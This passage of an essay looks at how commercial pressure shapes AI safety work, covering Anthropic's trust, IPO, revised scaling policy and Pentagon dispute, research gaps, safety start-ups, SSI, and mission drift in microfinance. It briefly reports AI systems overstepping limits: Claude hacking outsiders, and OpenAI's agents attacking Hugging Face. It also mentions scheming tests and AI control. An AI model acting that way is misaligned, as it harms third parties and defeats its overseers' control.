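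Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks such an alliance could form during a dispute over whether to delay a model for a few months of extra tests. The trustees would then have to weigh every confrontation against the risk of losing their power altogether.

The founders' special share will expire once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at a single election. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks this will happen long after the years in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world, so the founders will probably make the most important decisions.

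Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic has not published the trust's governing documents, so outsiders can't check all of this. As far as the public knows, the trust has only ever chosen directors.

### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each (Financer's *Anthropic IPO*), and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate private placement raised another $26 billion. The company's market value was $2.01 trillion when trading opened, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO*.

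Its sales had grown extraordinarily fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the figures up to June:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. It reported a pre-tax loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, mostly because it had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record a loss as those shares rose in value. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months, and any of them could put pressure on the company by threatening to leave.

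Outsiders cannot tell what share of Anthropic's staff or computing power goes to safety research, or whether that research kept pace with revenue, which grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. This is a serious gap because Anthropic justifies earning money by what the money makes possible. OpenAI named a figure when it promised resources to its Superalignment team, so outsiders could see that it had broken the promise.

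The listing made the people who decide on safety very rich. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. The company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are surely spread unevenly. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

If news of a delayed model took 5% off the share price, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Tallarita expects private investors to press the company when safety decisions hurt the stock. The founders' votes protect them from being outvoted, but everyone who holds shares would still lose money if the price fell. The founders have reduced their own temptation to put the share price ahead of safety by pledging to give away 80% of their wealth, though a founder with a $20 billion stake would still keep $4 billion.

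Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its mission might cost them money. It said its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports, and that it might delay or abandon opportunities. It also warned that its safeguards might prove inadequate, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were irresponsible.

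These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that a cautious decision surprised them, but they don't oblige Anthropic to be cautious. Zvi thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal business as possible.

### The public benefit fund

A month before the listing, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). The stake was worth about $48 billion at the company's May valuation and about $100 billion at the November opening price. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic did not disclose.

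The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* lists possible uses for the fund, including donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund cannot spend its shares on lobbying or political campaigns. The fund, the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations would together direct about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

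The fund could become one of the largest sources of charitable money in the world, but it is not a check on how Anthropic behaves. Anthropic would wholly own it, and the shares it holds would carry no votes. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, appoints the directors of the company whose shares it holds. Safety research could qualify for donations from Anthropic's fund, but the company has not reserved any of the fund for it. The fund would also lose value if Anthropic slowed down and its share price dropped.

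### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

The original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. This was unusual because Anthropic would have had to pause even if its rivals carried on.

Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in 2026, gave this up. According to Calvin, the company no longer commits to slowing down or stopping on its own when it can't show that the risk is low enough. Calvin also complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

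He has a reasonable point. Anthropic wrote the first policy before anyone knew what dangerous models would look like, and a company that stops alone may lose the influence its whole strategy depends on. But the old promise was valuable because keeping it would have required sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were approaching the level at which it might have applied.

The lack of limits on internal use matters because some of the worst failures have happened before release. After Claude hacked outsiders in several incidents, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, which Amodei named as one of the things the company could have handled better.

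The new policy probably saved Anthropic money by removing a possible reason to halt training, but it reduced the company's credibility. The 2023 version required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but the public does not know what the trustees thought of this change.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work, taking "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that it is safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this is the unilateral commitment that the company had just removed from its policy. In the prospectus, however, Zvi found that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but that most of its other proposals for slowing down would apply only if the whole industry adopted them.

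### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is better evidence that it will accept a loss for the sake of safety. In testing, the model found and exploited unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give only selected partners access, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against dangerous uses in hacking, biology and chemistry, but kept the original Mythos restricted.

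Anthropic had models of this class from February, so it kept them from ordinary customers for about four months. Amodei thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead. Nobody has reliably estimated the lost sales, but four months is a long time for a company whose revenue grew by 45% in one quarter that year.

Calvin's criticisms concern Anthropic's wider behaviour. Zvi counts the delay among decisions that came at substantial cost, but he also thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of those cases. An ordinary company might also have waited, because releasing a powerful hacking tool without safeguards could have brought lawsuits and a hostile government response.

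Gadinis credits the delay to the agreement between the trust and the founders, though he describes no specific action by the trust. He also observes that Anthropic felt it was leading at the time. A company four months ahead can wait four months and still be first. It would have to give up much more to delay a model after a rival had released an equally good one, and Anthropic has not yet faced that choice in public.

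### Palantir and the Pentagon

In November 2024 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a contractor whose software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked what part of this was "AI for humanity", since many of Anthropic's staff had joined because of its concern for safety. The partnership brought the company business and a relationship with the government, so any harm was to its reputation among staff who had joined for that reason.

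Anthropic resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation was far more dangerous than losing the contract because it could have driven away every customer that also worked for the military. Amodei wrote that the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future".

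The damage was limited in the end. Revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). But Anthropic could not have known this in February, so the refusal is good evidence that its leaders will risk a great deal for a principle.

The principle was fairly narrow, though, since Anthropic objected to two uses of its models and continued to accept other military work. The dispute is also better evidence of how the company treats a powerful customer than of whether it would stop building a model it could not control. There is no sign that the trust took part in either decision, and it did not need to, because the founders were already willing to refuse.

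### A resignation and the protests

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of training Anthropic's models, resigned and left the industry. He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

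Coxon had found Anthropic's safety work sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly develop AI beyond human ability without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. He thought competition made compromises on safety unavoidable.

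Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Hubinger, who now leads its alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it still lacked a plan for aligning a superintelligence and that its current work might not produce one.

Losing one researcher does little harm to a company of 5,300 people. Hubinger's reply is more damaging to the founding argument, which justifies building frontier models partly by the safety research they allow. Five years after Anthropic began, the person leading much of that research does not think it is clearly on course to succeed in time. He evidently still thinks the work is worth doing at Anthropic. The company also deserves some credit that he could write this two months before it sold shares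 to the public.

Protesters reached the same conclusion as Coxon. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, organised a march of nearly 200 people on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. About 400 people joined a second march in July (Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026)). In September, dozens of protesters urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026)). On the day Anthropic listed, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters, and police arrested four for blocking the entrance (The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026)).

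The marchers in March and July asked the head of every major lab to promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly did the same. This is close to Anthropic's view that the industry must slow down together, and the promise would not require the company to pause until its rivals agreed to. By July Anthropic had not directly answered the demand. The protesters in November wanted a ban on AI that improves itself, which Anthropic would find much harder to accept because such AI is central to the business plan it had just presented to investors.

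## Which neglected safety work customers will pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that their sales make safety research possible, and both publish a good deal of it. But AI companies have stronger reasons to do some kinds of safety research than others. A new hybrid adds most by doing the research that the large developers neglect, and it can support itself that way only if someone else will pay for the work.

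### What the large developers study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best. Better ways of training models with human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, making models reliable on unusual inputs for 13%, and testing for dangerous abilities for 11%. The other seven categories had only 11 papers between them.

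The researchers also asked how much each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation, and its usefulness to customers. Training on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot both less offensive and more helpful. Research on power-seeking AI helps much less. Most of the danger is in the future, so few customers would notice progress, and preventing power-seeking might make a model worse at pursuing long-term goals, which is much of what businesses want from AI agents.

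Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three kinds of work:

- building small models that misbehave on purpose, to test remedies on them, as Hubinger did with his deceptive version of Claude
- studying the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another
- designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave

The count is an imperfect measure of neglect because it leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reason to keep some defences secret from attackers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so that figure may reflect one company's interests more than commercial incentives in general.

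Companies pay less attention to what happens after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and became less interested in problems such as bias in deployed models. The paper also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, invented facts and addictive features.

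Smaller firms already sell products that address some of these gaps. Goodfire's probes can catch false claims, and Aligned AI built tools to reduce gender bias. A hospital that relies on a false claim from an AI may harm a patient and face a lawsuit, so it has reason to pay for tools that catch such claims. Remedies for addictive features are harder to sell, because a chatbot company may profit from its users' attachment. It would probably buy a chaperone like Aligned AI's only under pressure from regulators, courts or parents.

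### What experts would fund

A gap in the research is worth filling only if the work would reduce serious risks. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, each from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

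Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow ranked first, scoring 21.25 out of 25. The rest of the top five were testing whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, testing for deception and scheming, monitoring AI agents, and testing hacking ability.

Agent monitoring is the most encouraging result for hybrids, because Apollo sells it. Nine experts rated it, compared with three or four for each of the others in the top five. Forecasting ranked first based on three ratings of its importance, and one respondent worried that forecasting research would also help developers build more capable models.

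Research on interactions between AI systems took three of the top eleven places. The large developers published no safety papers on the subject in the period Delaney and colleagues studied, which makes it the clearest case of work that experts value and companies neglect. None of the hybrids has made this work a main product. A business will pay to stop its own agents from causing trouble, but it has less reason to study how its agents and thousands from other firms might together destabilise a market.

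Experts considered several kinds of security work important but too hard to do with $10 million, including controlling who can use a model and protecting its weights from theft. Companies have an advantage over small nonprofits in this work because developers already want to protect models that were expensive to train, and investors regularly put more than $10 million into one start-up.

Traditional machine learning theory, such as the study of why training settles on one solution rather than another, ranked near the bottom, so a lack of buyers doesn't by itself make work valuable. Theory closer to alignment did better. "Eliciting latent knowledge", which means drawing out information a model has learned even when its answers would otherwise hide it, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Requiring measurable progress within two years also counts against any theory that might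 take ten.

These rankings are rough. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and heard from about a tenth of them. Many areas received only three or four ratings, and respondents may have favoured their own fields. The survey also left out governance research, such as work on how governments could verify an agreement to slow AI development.

Set beside what the hybrids have managed to sell, the studies suggest this division of the work:

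| Kind of work | What the studies found | Most likely payer |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 39% of the large developers' papers | Developers, because it improves their products |
| Interpretability | 24% of the papers | Developers, and firms that want to control or learn from a model |
| Monitoring AI agents | Fourth of the experts' 105 areas | Businesses that use agents |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and scheming | 11% of the papers and three of the experts' top five areas | Developers, governments and donors |
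| Protecting models from theft | Important, but too hard for $10 million | Developers |
| Interactions between AI systems | No papers, but three of the experts' top eleven areas | No established buyer |
| Alignment theory | Important in parts, with slow progress | Donors, universities and governments |
| Governance research | Outside both studies | Donors and governments |

Hobbhahn worried that too few companies buy tests for dangerous abilities. Governance research has a more basic problem, because no developer would commission a study concluding that frontier developers should stop training larger models, even though such a study could be very valuable to the public.

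### Whether sales are good evidence

People who want more safety companies often say that revenue keeps researchers honest. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a 2026 forum post that collects arguments from both sides, quotes Dave Orr on how easily a nonprofit can do work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing. Funders typically decide once a year and have trouble measuring results, while a business finds out much sooner whether anyone wants what it makes.

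Kat Woods, who has founded several nonprofits, replies that customers mostly want their own lives to improve immediately. She says a company will get better at whatever its customers pay for, but "going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter". She accepts that grants distort a group's incentives too, but thinks sales distort them far more.

For a safety tool that many people must adopt, poor sales are more informative than good ones. Suppose a firm sells a test that shows whether an AI agent exceeds its permissions. If no customer renews, the firm learns that its test is too slow or too confusing to use, which a research group might not discover for years. Renewals show only that customers are satisfied, perhaps because the test reassures their insurer, and the test could still miss an agent that hides what it is doing. When a firm sells theory or a defence against systems that don't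 exist yet, it learns very little even from poor sales.

Grantmakers can also reward the wrong work for years, but a funder who cares about catastrophic risk, unlike an ordinary customer, at least tries to judge whether a project reduces it.

The forum post argues that companies invest in safety when unsafe products cost them money. xAI restricted its Grok chatbot's image generation after California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced new safety features after families sued over teenagers' deaths. The post predicts that stricter AI policy will create a market for safety, much as expensive data breaches created one for cybersecurity.

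The examples support the claim about financial pressure, but in each one somebody had already been harmed, and victims could sue or a prosecutor could act. As Hobbhahn pointed out, pressure that comes after the harm is no help against a disaster nobody survives. A law could require precautions in advance, but someone would first have to do the neglected work of deciding which precautions are needed.

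Supporters also say that companies get capital, data and access that nonprofits lack. The data advantage depends partly on who is allowed to see the data. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to information about deployed AI. If developers agreed, a nonprofit could study many of the failures that only suppliers see now.

### Investors who look for safety companies

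Some venture funds and training programmes now specialise in this market. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, founded the Safe AI Fund to back companies whose tools make AI safer. In *How profits can drive AI safety* he compares these companies to the cybersecurity industry, which he values at $300 billion, and argues that people use the internet more because they trust it.

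His examples differ a lot in how much they could reduce extreme risks. Lucid Computing uses cryptography to prove where an AI model is running, which could help governments enforce an agreement about advanced AI. The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, to make businesses more confident about using them. Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from attacks. Each may be a good investment, but a fund could fill its portfolio with companies like Chimera and hardly affect the chance of losing control of AI.

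Ralston, who invests in safety companies for a living, concedes that existential threats from misaligned systems "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and he wants public investment and international cooperation to address them.

BlueDot Impact runs an Incubator Week for founders and says at least four start-ups have come out of its AGI strategy course. Such programmes can give a new company advice and introductions before it has customers. They can also influence a group's legal form for reasons unrelated to its research, as Seldon Lab did for Luthien.

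### Whether someone else would have built it

If a safety product is profitable, a founder with no interest in catastrophic risk may build it anyway. When Ho wrote his list in 2023, well-funded start-ups were already selling software to monitor AI models. A safety-minded founder who entered that market with a similar product would mostly have taken customers from those start-ups.

Hobbhahn answered that the market would respond years too late, and there are precedents for that. Businesses could accept card payments online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made this much easier for programmers, didn't start until 2010. If a safety-minded founder sells a good monitor in 2026 and an ordinary firm would have sold an equally good one in 2027, the founder has provided one extra year of protection, which could matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrive in that year.

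The founder can also add safety features that customers would not notice were missing. Every customer wants a monitor that catches accidental deletions, and the founder could make it look for disguised sabotage too, though hardly anyone has asked for that. An ordinary firm would probably leave this feature out because it takes engineers' time and brings in few sales, so the rest of the product has to subsidise it slightly. Much of the company's distinctive contribution may lie in features like this, and a manager short of money would be tempted to cut them.

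### A test of budget and transfer

A simple calculation can illustrate when a company does more for safety than a nonprofit. Its numbers are invented. Suppose the nonprofit spends its whole budget on safety research, and call the result one unit of safety. A company has *k* times that budget. It spends a share *s* on equally good research and the rest on its product, where each unit of spending yields *t* units of safety. The company does more only if

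k(s + (1 − s)t) > 1

If a company has three times the nonprofit's budget and spends 20% of it on research, the research produces 0.6 units, so its product work must supply at least another 0.4 to match the nonprofit's 1. The company spends 2.4 units on its product, so *t* must exceed about 0.17 for it to do more than the nonprofit. The company does less if *t* is 0.1, with a total of 0.84, and more if *t* is 0.3, with a total of 1.32.

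| Company's budget compared with the nonprofit's | Share spent on safety research | Transfer (*t*) needed to match the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20% | 0.58 |
| 3 times | 20% | 0.17 |
| 3 times | 5% | 0.30 |
| 10 times | 5% | 0.05 |

Hobbhahn's case for safety products amounts to claiming that *t* is high for tools such as agent monitors. For ordinary consulting or a chatbot subscription, *t* is close to zero, so the company has to spend more on research than the nonprofit's entire budget. If the company had three times the nonprofit's budget, it would have to spend over a third of it on research that earns nothing.

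The test's most serious omission is the harm a company can do by making AI more capable. Letting *t* fall below zero accounts for this harm. A frontier developer with 100 times the nonprofit's budget that spends 5% on safety research would produce five units from that research alone. If each dollar of its other spending sets safety back by as much as six cents of research would advance it, the loss is 5.7 units and the company does more harm than good. At two cents, the loss is 1.9 units and the company still does three times as much good as the nonprofit. People who disagree about Anthropic may agree about the quality of its safety research and differ by only a few cents in their estimates of the harm done by each dollar of its other spending.

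The formula also counts secret research the same as published research and leaves out what would have happened without the company. If a rival would have sold the same product, *t* should include only the safety that the rival would have left out. Investors' money mostly wouldn't have gone to nonprofits, which counts in the company's favour, but its researchers might well have worked for a nonprofit.

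None of these companies publishes enough for anyone to calculate its result, but the calculation still shows what a supporter has to believe. For example, someone who wants to leave a nonprofit for a company three times its size can ask whether a dollar of that company's product work is worth 17 cents of research.

### Grants, and fortunes made from AI

Donors paid for the early research on AI control, a neglected area of safety work, before it had customers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed this set of methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. The large developers had published nothing on AI control by mid-2024, according to Delaney and colleagues. By 2025, Google DeepMind and staff at the British government's AI Security Institute had endorsed the approach, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Monitoring AI agents has since become a business.

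Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood now has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that OpenAI called Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the $250,000 per researcher assumed earlier, the grant would cover 144 researchers for a year, before any large computing bills.

AI safety may receive far more philanthropic money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. So far only Anthropic has done so. The estimate covers giving to every cause, and many of the new donors care about global health or animal welfare. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the funders on Manifund's list combined expect to give in 2026.

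Much of this money is still only a promise. The 80% that Anthropic's founders pledged was worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A month earlier, Sataua (2026) had used the last private share price to value it at nearly $80 billion (*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In the same article, Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warns that spending such sums well is hard.

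AI safety groups lost a major funder in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. The fund had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* uses the collapse to argue that nonprofits are fragile. Start-ups are fragile too, and a fall in AI shares could hurt both by shrinking donors' wealth and making investors more cautious.

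Donations from AI fortunes can also compromise independence. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that safety researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic because they fear losing grants or jobs. The nonprofit calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder. That is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's large share of the giving on Manifund's list, although Coefficient's main backer, Moskovitz, has an indirect stake in Anthropic. Criticism is still possible, since the Center for AI Safety led a public statement against Anthropic that more than 1,000 people signed. But the concern will grow if the founders' pledges turn into grants, because a safety group without paying customers could then still depend on the share price of the company it studies.

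### Safe Superintelligence and patient investors

Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid both customers and donors. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. In their founding statement, which Stocktwits quotes in *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*, they promised that safety and progress would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

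Investors accepted this, and SSI raised $1 billion within four months, Singh reports. It raised about $2 billion more in 2025, when it had around 20 employees, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. That round valued SSI at six times what it was worth the previous September, though it had no revenue.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI's money went further than it seemed. He said rival labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their researchers' time to build product features, while SSI could put nearly everything into research. Patel replied that OpenAI, by public estimates, spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total by then.

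By then the original plan was less firm. Asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said it might take too long, and that people need to see powerful AI in use because they can't easily imagine it. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and early. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them and fixed what went wrong. This is close to the case for learning from customers, and the head of the lab most determined to do without them now accepted part of it.

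SSI also lost a founder to a much richer competitor, even though it had no products. Gross, who had been chief executive, left for Meta's superintelligence unit in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Sutskever took over.

In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested in SSI after a rare look at its secret research. SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) says the deal will increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Nvidia reportedly put in about $5 billion. In *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, Globes expects SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's chips, and reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them said in August that a first model was imminent, but there has been no sign of a public launch since.

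Patient investors have spared SSI from having to please customers, but they still want a return, and SSI has offered them only a very capable model. Outsiders can't tell how much of its work concerns safety. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, noted in August that the company had published no research in two years. SSI has raised roughly 200 times the amount of Redwood's grant, but other safety researchers can't yet use what it has learned.

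## How commercial organisations lose their mission, and which safeguards have held

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to escape commercial pressure, but two years later some of its investors were reportedly pressing for a product. Researchers have studied charities that became companies, which faced the same pressure long before AI. Organisations seldom start drifting from their mission because someone decides to abandon it.

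### How drift happens

Some mission drift happens because organisations reward the work they can measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable tasks, the employee spends less time on the others. Suppose a manager at a safety company divides 40 hours a week between signing customers and checking whether the company's monitor would catch a scheming model. The board can count contracts every week, but it may not learn for years whether the checking was any good. If both tasks are equally tiring, even a small bonus for contracts would lead the manager to spend all 40 hours on sales, unless their own concern for safety made them keep some for checking. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly could not get the computing power it asked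 for, also did work that was hard to measure.

Holmström and Milgrom suggested paying a fixed salary or giving the two kinds of task to different people. Apollo separated the tasks when it set up a separate product team. But whoever divides the budget between the teams is still responsible for both kinds of task.

Growth also changes who works at an organisation, and Hobbhahn worried about employees who would only want to ship the product. Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado (2010) compared two Bolivian lenders to the poor, both of which had grown out of charities. BancoSol hired some people for their social commitment and others for their banking skills, and the two groups fought so bitterly that the business suffered. Caja Los Andes hired mostly new graduates with neither background and trained them in its own methods, which largely avoided the conflict.

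Owning shares changes what those employees stand to lose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls staff and suppliers with a large stake in future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against profit-seeking shareholders but not against superstakeholders, whom an AI company can hardly replace. OpenAI's employees had a share sale at risk when they threatened to leave in 2023. The sums at Anthropic are now much larger. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) puts the founders' combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, which reduced the value of that stake by about $26 billion.

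Each funding round gives investors another chance to ask for concessions. A founder who sells 20% of a company in each of four rounds keeps 41% of it, but the timing of the rounds can matter more than the percentage. A company with two years of cash left can refuse investors who want it to close a research team, but it probably can't with only two months left. OpenAI loosened its limit on investors' returns as it needed more capital, and then removed it.

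People also come to believe what suits them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of volunteers identical papers from a lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Of the pairs who knew which side they were on before reading the papers, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who found out afterwards. Knowing their side had changed how they read the evidence. Hobbhahn worried about this bias when he imagined persuading himself that selling training environments would pay for more safety research. The experiment suggests writing down the conditions for stopping a project before anyone knows how much money stopping it would cost.

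Finally, a buyer may take over the company and abandon its mission. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales showed in 2017 how this can happen even when most shareholders care about the mission. Suppose a buyer offers $110 for shares worth $100 and plans to close the safety team. An owner of 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by selling and has almost no chance of stopping the takeover by refusing, so thousands of owners may each sell while hoping the bid fails. A board that expects such a bid may close the team itself to raise the share price and keep the company independent. Hart and Zingales called the result "amoral drift".

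### What happened to microfinance

Microfinance lenders offer small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and became companies in the 1990s and 2000s because investors could supply far more money than donors, the same reason AI organisations now give.

Compartamos, a Mexican microfinance bank, is the most disputed case. It started as a charity in 1990 and became a company ten years later. In April 2007 its owners, who had invested about $6 million, sold 30% of their shares on the stock market for about $450 million. None of the proceeds went to the bank or its borrowers, who were paying close to 100% a year in interest and tax. Richard Rosenberg of CGAP, a microfinance research group at the World Bank, calculated that the bank earned more than 50% a year on its owners' capital, compared with about 15% for Mexican banks overall. Muhammad Yunus, who founded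 Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, said Compartamos had joined the moneylenders it should have replaced.

Compartamos is a less clear case of mission drift than critics supposed. It had also charged high interest rates as a charity, to grow without donations. Charities and public development bodies owned about two-thirds of the shares, so they received most of the gain. The bank had also grown from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000, and its typical loan was still only a few hundred dollars. It still served the people it was founded to serve, but it didn't pass on the savings to them as it became more efficient.

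Two later experiments tested what this meant for borrowers. In one, Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015) randomly chose areas of northern Mexico for Compartamos to expand into, then surveyed more than 16,000 households there and in comparable areas. They found no large benefit across 37 outcomes after an average of 27 months of access to loans at about 110% a year, and little sign of the harm that critics expected.

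In the other experiment, Karlan and Zinman had Compartamos vary its interest rate at random across 80 regions. Over 29 months, a rate 10% lower led people to borrow about 19% more, and the bank's profits stayed about the same. Compartamos could apparently have charged the poor less and served more of them at no cost to its shareholders. An organisation can neglect its mission even when the mission doesn't conflict with profit, because nobody checks whether it does.

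Studies of many lenders reach different conclusions about mission drift, partly because they address different questions. Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch (2009) compared 346 lenders with nearly 18 million borrowers. Women made up 85% of borrowers at the median nonprofit but 52% at the median microfinance bank, and the banks made much larger loans relative to local incomes. The banks may have chosen richer customers from the start rather than drifted towards them.

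Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010) looked for changes in 379 lenders from 74 countries, using data spanning 11 years. The average loan did not grow across the industry, and lenders did not move towards cities or away from group loans. This is the best evidence that commercial lenders need not drift from their mission. But the sample included only lenders that rating agencies had assessed, and these were probably better run than most. Higher profit per customer was also associated with larger loans in the sample.

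Cull and colleagues (2011) studied 245 large lenders to see how the expense of regulatory supervision affected them. Supervised lenders were not clearly less profitable, but they made larger loans and lent less to women. They seem to have recovered the cost by serving fewer of the customers who were expensive to reach. A safety company could similarly protect its margins from a new expense by cutting research that its customers wouldn't miss.

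### Telling drift from adaptation

An organisation that never changes its plans may also fail its mission, so researchers need a way to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. Robert Christen argued in 2001 that larger microfinance loans in Latin America often reflected the lender's original strategy or growth in customers' businesses. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz (2011) added that a lender may take on richer customers to subsidise poorer ones.

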